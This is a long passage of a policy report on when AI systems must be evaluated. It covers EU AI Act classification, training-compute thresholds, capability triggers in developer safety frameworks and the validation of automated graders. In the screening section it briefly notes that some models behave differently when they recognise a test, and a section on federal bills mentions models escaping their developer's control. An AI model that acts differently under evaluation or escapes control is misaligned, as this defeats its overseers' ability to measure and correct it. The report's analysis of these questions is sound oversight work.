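Article 6(3) uses the type of task as a stand-in for harm, so a system that meets one of the conditions doesn't face a separate test of how much harm it could do. This makes the rule easier to apply, but the European Commission accepts that "certain risks might remain". Even a highly procedural task can do harm, as when England's Covid cases were lost in copying rows from one file to another. A program that wrongly marks a claimant's medical letter as a duplicate could also cause that person to lose a benefit, even though it never assesses the claim.

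### The exception for profiling

None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or finances, so credit scoring is profiling. If the sample logistic regression counts as AI at all, it is therefore always high-risk when a lender uses it to judge a person's creditworthiness.

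In a less obvious example from the European Commission, an employer uses a system to find hiring decisions that depart from its usual pattern. The system might qualify under the third condition, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and remains high-risk. A customs system that rates shipments by route and contents does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

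The record summariser is harder to place. In a hospital, it would usually be high-risk only through the Act's separate route for regulated products such as medical devices, to which Article 6(3) doesn't apply. If a benefits office used the same model to condense claimants' files, the provider could call this a preparatory task, but leaving a diagnosis out of the summary may determine the outcome of the claim. The draft guidelines allow a system to file visa documents only if it doesn't filter out or hide any of them, whereas a summariser has to omit some information.

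The Act's high-risk rules would probably not have covered Robodebt. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, but people wrote Robodebt's averaging rule, so it would probably not meet the Act's definition of AI.

### Registering an exempt system

Providers decide for themselves whether Article 6(3) applies, much as employers in New York classify their own hiring tools. They have to document the system's intended purpose, the listed use, the condition they rely on and why the system doesn't profile anyone. They don't have to include test results, so a provider can release a system without measuring how often it is wrong. Authorities can review the classification later and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

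Providers must also register the exempt system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this duty, but Parliament and the Council refused, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps registration but no longer requires providers to summarize their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, and authorities can request the full assessment. The public can therefore see that a provider claims a "narrow procedural task" but can't see the reasons for the claim in the database.

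The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. The Commission can also change the four conditions through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

### How often classification is unclear

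While the EU AI Act was still in negotiation, the German AI initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems under the draft texts. Its *AI Act* (2023) reports that 18% were high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. People still quote these figures, but the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 analysis did not consider Article 6(3). The sample also came mainly from industry.

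A newer study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, had fewer unclear cases. It classified the riskiest use of AI at each of 628 German startups, with help from a language model and manual checks, and reached no conclusion for 69 of the startups (11%). Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and 48.3% were low-risk.

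The final text is probably easier to apply than the drafts, but the fall from 40% to 11% doesn't show how much easier, because the two studies used different samples and methods. A better test of the conditions would be to have ten providers independently classify the same 50 systems and count how often their answers differ.

### Comparing the harm with the cost of validation

An organisation can also estimate the harm in money. Suppose two tools are each used 20,000 times a year and make one error in every 10,000 uses, and validating either costs $15,000. An error by the first tool costs $50,000, perhaps because it injures a patient. An error by the second costs $20, perhaps because someone has to reprint a letter.

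| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a year | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of each error | $50,000 | $20 |
| Cost of errors a year | $100,000 | $40 |
| Time to recover $15,000 if validation prevented every error | 8 weeks | 375 years |

Validating the first tool would pay for itself within a year if it prevented only 15% of the damage. The second tool isn't worth validating at this price. A criterion based on complexity or failure history could not distinguish the two tools, because they may run identical code and they fail equally often.

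The number of uses matters as much as the cost of each error. If people used the second tool 20 million times a year, its errors would cost $40,000 a year, and validation could be worthwhile even though no single error did much harm. A scheme based only on the worst injury, like the one in IEC 62304, would not account for this.

The calculation treats errors as isolated, but Robodebt's error was in the method, so it affected person after person with an irregular income. The debts averaged about $4,000 each. The calculation also adds up costs that fall on different people, since an agency pays for validation and a welfare recipient pays the false debt. Organisations that count only their own costs will validate too little, which is a good reason to set a rule rather than let them decide.

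### When nobody knows the error rate

Sorting tools this way requires knowing their error rates, but organisations validate tools partly to find those rates out. The harm may be just as uncertain. Even after the event, two teams with extensive public health data reached very different conclusions about the harm from England's lost Covid cases.

One response is to ignore the error rate when deciding how much scrutiny a tool needs. IEC 62304 assumes that the software will fail and considers only the consequences. A hospital can tell without a study that a wrong phenytoin dose can kill. The drawback is some needless scrutiny of dangerous tools that hardly ever fail.

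An organisation can also work backwards from the cost of validation to the error rate that would justify it. Validating the first tool pays for itself within a year if it prevents $15,000 of harm. At 20,000 uses a year and $50,000 an error, that takes only one error in about 67,000 uses, assuming that validation would prevent all the errors. To be 95% confident that the rate was lower, the organisation would need about 200,000 checked uses without an error, or ten years of use. It almost certainly has no such record, so it should validate the tool. The second tool would have to be wrong in one use out of 27 before validation paid for itself, and its users would probably notice errors that frequent.

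If the answer is still unclear, a small test can show whether a large one is necessary. Suppose staff check 300 outputs of each tool at $5 each and find no errors. By the 3/r formula, this supports an error rate below 1%, or fewer than 200 errors a year for each tool. At that rate, the second tool would cause less than $4,000 of harm a year, so the organisation can stop testing it after spending $1,500. The first could still cause up to $10 million of harm, so the organisation needs to keep testing it.

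These methods work less well when the designers overlook a type of harm. The people affected can often point it out. For example, anyone who had moved between casual jobs and benefits could have explained what averaging would do. Canada's questionnaire gives points for consulting people outside the project, but at most 10 of the 77 points available for reducing risk.

All of these replies depend on somebody knowing what the tool is for. Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat a general-purpose AI system presented as suitable for almost anything as high-risk, unless the provider consistently excluded the high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted those uses. But the developer of the underlying language model may not know what other companies will build with it, and so can't estimate the harm an error could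 do or the number of uses.

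## Deciding which general-purpose AI models must be evaluated

The harm a tool's errors can do depends on what the tool is used for, and a general-purpose model has many uses. The same language model can summarise a patient's notes, write software or answer questions about viruses. Lawmakers have therefore looked for criteria for requiring evaluation that don't depend on use. The most common is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Others are what the model can do and how much money its developer has.

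### Estimating training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a very large amount of text. Its parameters are the weights that training adjusts. For each token, the computer uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore:

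training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10²⁵.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Its training used 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An official who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get a figure about 18 times too high.

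### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The European Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³, as a rough guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. That status brings lighter duties, such as documentation.

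California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act covers "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, produce general output and can be adapted to a range of tasks, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

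| Threshold | 70 billion parameters (6.3 × 10²⁴) | 400 billion parameters (3.6 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³: general-purpose model, EU guide | Above | Above |
| 10²⁵: presumed systemic risk, EU | Below | Above |
| 10²⁶: frontier model, California and New York | Below | Below |

The smaller model would cross the EU's upper threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The larger one would need about 42 trillion tokens to count as a frontier model in either state.

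Neither state prescribes a particular evaluation. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report when they release a model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models have no duties under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law would therefore not apply to a firm that turned somebody else's model into a record summariser.

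California's lawmakers narrowed SB 53 before passing it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, left out foundation models below the compute threshold, and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers, which makes the law slower to correct if its thresholds turn out to be wrong.

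### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds as an initial filter to pick out models for a closer look. More compute generally produces more capable models, and capable models can do more harm. Compute is also easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. Officials therefore know in advance which models to expect, which is an advantage over any test of the finished model.

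Heim and Koessler don't propose using compute to decide how dangerous a model is. The EU's rule is close to what they had in mind, since exceeding 10²⁵ floating-point operations in training only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it if other evidence, such as benchmark scores or the number of users, suggests that the model poses systemic risk.

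Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, replied that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts her argument that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. If a developer can make a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, the model never gets the closer look that Heim and Koessler wanted.

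*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts much of the criticism but still prefers compute because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify models of concern in advance. In comments to California, the legal research group LawAI called compute an "excellent initial filter" and suggested combining it with capability evaluations, tiers and exemptions. LawAI would judge any definition by how well it tracks risk, how well it resists circumvention, how clear it is and how well it adapts to change. Compute is the clearest trigger in use, but later evidence has weakened the case for it on the other three criteria.

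### What a training count misses

A model can get better answers by using more compute on each question, for example by reasoning at length or making many attempts and keeping the best. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. A 500-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes 7 × 10¹³ operations, and an answer that uses 500,000 tokens of reasoning takes 1,000 times as many. The model may solve much harder problems with the longer reasoning, but its legal status doesn't change because its training compute is still 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

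*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could break the whole approach, because users could raise a model below the threshold to the level of models above it. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it, though, and finding ways to use it takes skilled research. Still, the paper shows a system that kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Counting this compute toward the legal threshold would be awkward, because a model's status would depend on how each customer used it.

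Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Suppose a company has a 32-billion-parameter model whose original training took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Training it further on 10 billion tokens generated by a stronger model adds 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 0.05%. The small model may gain much of the stronger one's skill and still be well below every upper threshold. DeepSeek did something similar in January 2025, and its 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests.

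The AI Act's preamble includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data in the training total, but that changes little. If the stronger model generating the data had 400 billion parameters, producing 10 billion tokens would add only 8 × 10²¹ operations.

New York's original law covered distilled models with compute costs above $5 million, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes, but the amended definition of a frontier model counts only operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the extra training in the example costs about $2,700. The original clause could therefore cover such a model only if the cost of its original training counted too.

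Training methods also improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, a developer could match a model that only just crossed California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by using 10²⁵ about 27 months later. The law would impose no duties for the later model, even though it was equally capable.

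The number of models above each threshold is growing. Epoch AI, a research group, had found more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ and 81 would exceed 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the number added rising each year. Many of these models will be ordinary by then, and evaluating them all could strain both regulators and developers.

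Better training methods are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because dangerous abilities become available with less compute. The growing number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, so that regulators can concentrate on the strongest models. The right choice depends on the rule's purpose. If the purpose is to catch a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, because the ability stays dangerous when models trained with less compute acquire it. If the purpose is to examine whatever is new in the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise, and a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

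### Triggers based on capability

A capability threshold requires more scrutiny once a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how its developer trained it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set such thresholds in their safety frameworks for help with biological or chemical weapons and for automating AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set them for cyberattacks, which Anthropic's 2024 policy listed only as a capability to investigate and monitor. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards before release.

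The companies revise these documents often, and they use different criteria to decide when a new model needs a full evaluation. Anthropic's policy from October 2024 required one if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully evaluated. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the number of operations with improvements in how well the developer uses them, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. For example, a model that used twice as many operations as the last fully evaluated model and got 2.5 times as much from each would have five times the effective compute, so it would need a full evaluation.

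In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In later versions, it promises regular evaluations of its most powerful models instead. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every new frontier model the company plans to release, as well as updates and distilled models that turn out to be much more capable than expected. Including distilled models matters because a compute threshold is most likely to miss them.

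These evaluations mostly work by ruling out a danger. If a model fails a test that any dangerous model would pass, the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. If it passes, the developer learns much less, because a model that answers exam questions about viruses may still be little help in a laboratory.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model would give serious help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer by itself. Both decisions resemble the rule in IEC 62304 that treats medical software as class C until its developers have classified it.

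Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level and assesses a model more closely if it reaches that threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, though the company concluded that it was still below the dangerous level.

A model's risk can remain uncertain for a long time. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 with one built around regular risk reports, it said that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests. The tests could therefore no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that it was high. Laboratory studies with human participants give better evidence, but they took so long that stronger models were available by the time the results were ready.

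### Comparing a new model with a safe one

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has a lighter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the developer has to know its design well. The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, and the new model must meet three conditions:

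- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, which can be quick ones, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- It has no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk.

A developer whose model qualifies can skip the independent outside evaluators that the code otherwise requires. This exemption suits a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has already passed, and it sensibly reduces needless scrutiny. The rule also prevents slow drift. If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, ten one-point increases would add up to ten points without a full assessment.

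The benchmark condition is the weakest of the three. Suppose the reference and the new model each answer 200 questions and get about half right. A difference of up to ten points could be chance, so a developer who allows a wide margin of error might overlook a real improvement. With 5,000 questions, chance could explain a difference of only about two points. More questions don't help if the benchmark is too easy. Two models that both score 99% may differ greatly on harder tasks, and this becomes more likely as the reference gets stronger.

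The last condition covers only known differences. A distilled model might acquire the reference model's skills without its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and a developer that never checked would have no known difference to report.

### Needing a test to decide who needs testing

Capability is closer than compute to what lawmakers care about, but it is a circular trigger because someone has to evaluate a model to find out whether it is capable enough to need an evaluation. This is a small problem for a company that already tests all its new models, but a much bigger one for a developer that would rather not know. If the law imposes duties only on models with proven dangerous abilities, a developer can avoid the duties most easily by not testing for those abilities. Canada's questionnaire has a similar flaw when it gives the lowest score to a department that doesn't know the answer.

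One way to decide which models need a full evaluation is to screen every model with a cheap test. Suppose developers release 200 large models in a year, and ten of them have a dangerous ability. A quick automated test costs $2,000 per model, catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A full evaluation costs $500,000 per model.

| | Full evaluation of every model | Screening first |
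|---|---|---|
| Full evaluations | 200 | 28 |
| Dangerous models fully evaluated | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless models fully evaluated | 190 | 19 |
| Total cost | $100 million | $14.4 million |

Screening avoids 171 needless evaluations in this example but wrongly exempts one dangerous model. A regulator could lower the pass mark to catch that model, but this would cause more false alarms. The marking also has to be reliable, and the test has to draw out what the model can do. A developer that allows one short attempt at each question will see less ability than a customer who pays for long reasoning, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses a version of this method, with automated tests first and deeper investigation of models that score high.

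A safety margin accounts for how much a model's scores may rise between tests. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60% and scores can rise by 15 points before the next evaluation, the warning threshold should be 45%. Developers can only guess the size of that rise from past progress, so the margin needs to be larger when progress is speeding up. It should also allow for users who find better ways to prompt the model or combine it with other software.

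Regulators can decide which models to evaluate by looking at the developer instead of the model's compute or capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published an argument that rules tied to a model's characteristics may soon be outdated. Powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and their risks come partly from that software and from the compute used to run them. A developer's spending is harder to disguise. Few companies can spend billions of dollars on AI development, and those that do are likely to have the strongest models, whatever techniques they use.

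A developer's revenue is a poor substitute for its spending when deciding which models must be evaluated. A laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors and sold nothing would not count as a large developer in California or New York, even if it had the best model in the world. The first version of New York's RAISE Act avoided this problem by defining a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models. The amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

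A spending threshold can also miss strong models, because distillation lets a company obtain one with little money. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would combine thresholds for compute, the cost of compute, evaluation results, revenue and research spending. If a model is covered only when it exceeds every threshold, falling below one is enough to exempt it. If exceeding any one is enough, the rule covers a distilled model with a high evaluation score, but also more harmless models. It would be sensible to require a full evaluation of any model that exceeds a compute or spending threshold, and a cheap screening test of any other widely used general-purpose model.

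### Bills before Congress

Most American proposals have started from the same number as the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that US bills often set a high training threshold. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has now joined California and New York in having a frontier AI law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, also largely followed the states' definitions.

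Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned part of that draft into the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report and report critical incidents |
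| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed outside organisation to assess its risks continuously |

The spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. The tests are better than one based on revenue alone, but they require both revenue and spending, so the laboratory with $3 billion and no products would apparently stay in the lowest tier. Its model would require outside assessment only if the government found an imminent catastrophic risk.

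The bill also lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but not lower them. Raising them would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but would not address dangerous abilities that emerge in models below the 10²⁶ compute threshold. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower its compute threshold.

Three more proposals followed in the autumn, including a draft bill that Anthropic circulated and Politico published in October. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a company and its frontier models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.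 The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both bills with a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has put forward without Obernolte's formal support.

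Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, even for internal use. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release and leave the testing to independent organisations. Both would require evaluation before a model is deployed or released, so a developer couldn't avoid it by failing to measure what its model can do. Testing before internal use is the stronger rule, because a company may use a model for its own research for months before selling it. Both rules still need a definition of which models are advanced enough to require evaluation.

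Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, without waiting for Congress, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately. If the compute needed for a given performance still halves every eight months, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations when the bill passes would take about 2 × 10²⁵ by the time the evaluations began.

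## Deciding when an automated grader needs validation

Experts can mark a few hundred of a model's answers, but a large evaluation may produce tens of thousands, so developers usually use a grader, a program or model that marks answers as right or wrong. The grader is also an automated tool, and its errors change the score. If it passes bad answers, a record summariser looks safer than it is. If it rejects good ones, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may look too weak to need stronger safeguards.

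The common graders, from seemingly simplest to most complex, are exact text matching, unit tests for code, and a language model acting as a judge. A rule that exempted simple graders from validation would probably exempt the first two, but both have badly distorted well-known benchmarks.

### Text matching

A text-matching grader compares the model's answer with a stored one. It is deterministic and anyone can read its code, but it may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

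Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used a grader of this kind for 1,324 difficult maths problems on its public leaderboard. The grader looked for each answer in a closing sentence with fixed wording, converted it to a standard mathematical form and compared it with the stored answer. DeepSeek's models usually put their answers in a box instead, so the grader found nothing and marked even correct answers wrong.

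Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average model got credit for 61 more problems when the company re-evaluated all 3,751 models with a better grader. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. The old grader had partly measured whether a model copied the closing sentence. Staff first noticed the problem because Qwen's scores were far below those its developer had reported. They would probably have found it sooner by reading 20 of the rejected answers.

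A grader that only matches numbers can also make mistakes. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* discusses a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its makers ran each task three times and accepted answers within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range contained only that number, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation. After the makers regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one that nobody could reproduce any more, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95%. These errors had been hard to notice when the best agents scored about 20%, because most of the rejected answers were wrong.

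### Unit tests for code

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real Python projects, gives a model a problem description and grades its fix with unit tests, which run a piece of code and check the result. The model can't see these tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after three software engineers independently reviewed each task, so people had already made a serious attempt to validate this grader.

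OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), and OpenAI says in its summary that the tests in these tasks reject correct solutions. In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't. In another 26, they checked for features it didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous problems. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task's description never mentions, so a working fix that used another name failed.

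The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for models. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would be about 16% of the total. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page about it.

Because 16% of the tasks were close to impossible, a model could hardly score above 84% legitimately, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, so it stopped reporting them and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

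A day after that recommendation, a post titled *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* argued that the new benchmark had more serious flaws than the old one. A reader who had audited the whole benchmark commented that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation later in 2026, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder gives an example in which the task description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

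Unit tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for their own inconsistency. Some of the rejected fixes only had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Passing the tests verifies a fix only against what the test writer thought to check. A company that wants to know whether an agent can replace a programmer needs evidence closer to the maintainers' decisions.

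### Measuring agreement with a model judge

A language model can grade answers that have no stored solution to compare against, such as summaries of patient records. Evaluators usually validate this kind of grader by comparing its marks with experts' marks, but the percentage that match can be misleading.

Suppose experts consider 90 of 100 answers correct. Judge A passes all 100, so it agrees with the experts 90% of the time but detects no errors. Judge B also agrees 90% of the time, and it rejects half of the wrong answers.

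| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers passed | 90 | 85 |
| Correct answers rejected | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong answers passed | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement with experts | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by chance if each kept passing the same share of answers:

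kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Judge A passes 100% of answers and the experts pass 90%, so chance agreement is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1, or 0.9. Its kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9), or 0. Judge B's chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and its kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several benchmarks. On 350 items with objectively correct labels, GPT-4o from 2024 agreed with the labels 67% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. A good result on one benchmark didn't guarantee a good result on another. One Llama model came fifth on a test of human preferences but close to last on these items.

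Similar average scores can also hide disagreement. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), an automated judge and human raters scored a university chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for how well they matched its source documents. Their averages were 1.67 and 1.63, but kappa was only 0.40 because they often gave different marks to the same answer.

Experts don't agree perfectly with one another, so the kappa between them is a reasonable target for an automated grader. It averaged 0.80 in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), where 27 of the 54 automated judges tested performed at about the human level.

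Results in medicine are mixed. Across 13 studies reviewed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. When researchers altered the medical concepts that one judge had to check, its kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.24. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers judges of chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had a respectable kappa of 0.74 overall, but it ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion, so the overall figure is a poor guide for an evaluator who needs the lowest-scoring one.

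### Judges that favour their own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. Revealing the names reduced the effect by less than a tenth of a place, so hiding them does little to prevent this bias. The doctors' review of the answers was unfinished, so nobody yet knows which model's rankings were most accurate.

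Judges may seem to favour their own answers because they are unsure on hard questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that the judge had got wrong, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and found that the judge often preferred that one too. They attribute about 90% of the self-preference measured in earlier studies to this uncertainty. They tested older models, and some bias remained in about half of the cases.

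The right remedy depends on the cause of the judge's errors. A judge that favours its own answers can still compare two models from other developers, but one that can't recognise wrong answers to hard questions will give both models undeserved marks.

### Order and length

Judges that compare two answers used to depend heavily on which came first. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs. Beyond the changes from simply repeating the question, swapping changed 37% and 21% of the verdicts of two judges from 2024, but at most 6% for five judges from 2026. The problem returned in cheaper models that output only a probability for each option, where swapping changed up to 24% of verdicts.

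Consistent verdicts don't prove that an automated grader is sound. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when asked the same question again. But it chose the answer in one particular position about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both positions.

The evidence on length is less consistent. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 judges marked down a good answer when it was padded with empty words. But Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer medical answers may contain more useful information, while padding adds none. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that a Llama model preferred padded answers and a Claude model preferred shorter ones, so evaluators should test the judge they intend to use.

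### Correcting the pass rate

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its overall score. Suppose a judge passes 60% of a model's answers. Experts have marked a sample, which shows that the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, so it passes the other 20% of wrong answers. If *t* is the true share of correct answers, then:

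0.60 = 0.90 × *t* + 0.20 × (1 − *t*)

*t* = (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 57%

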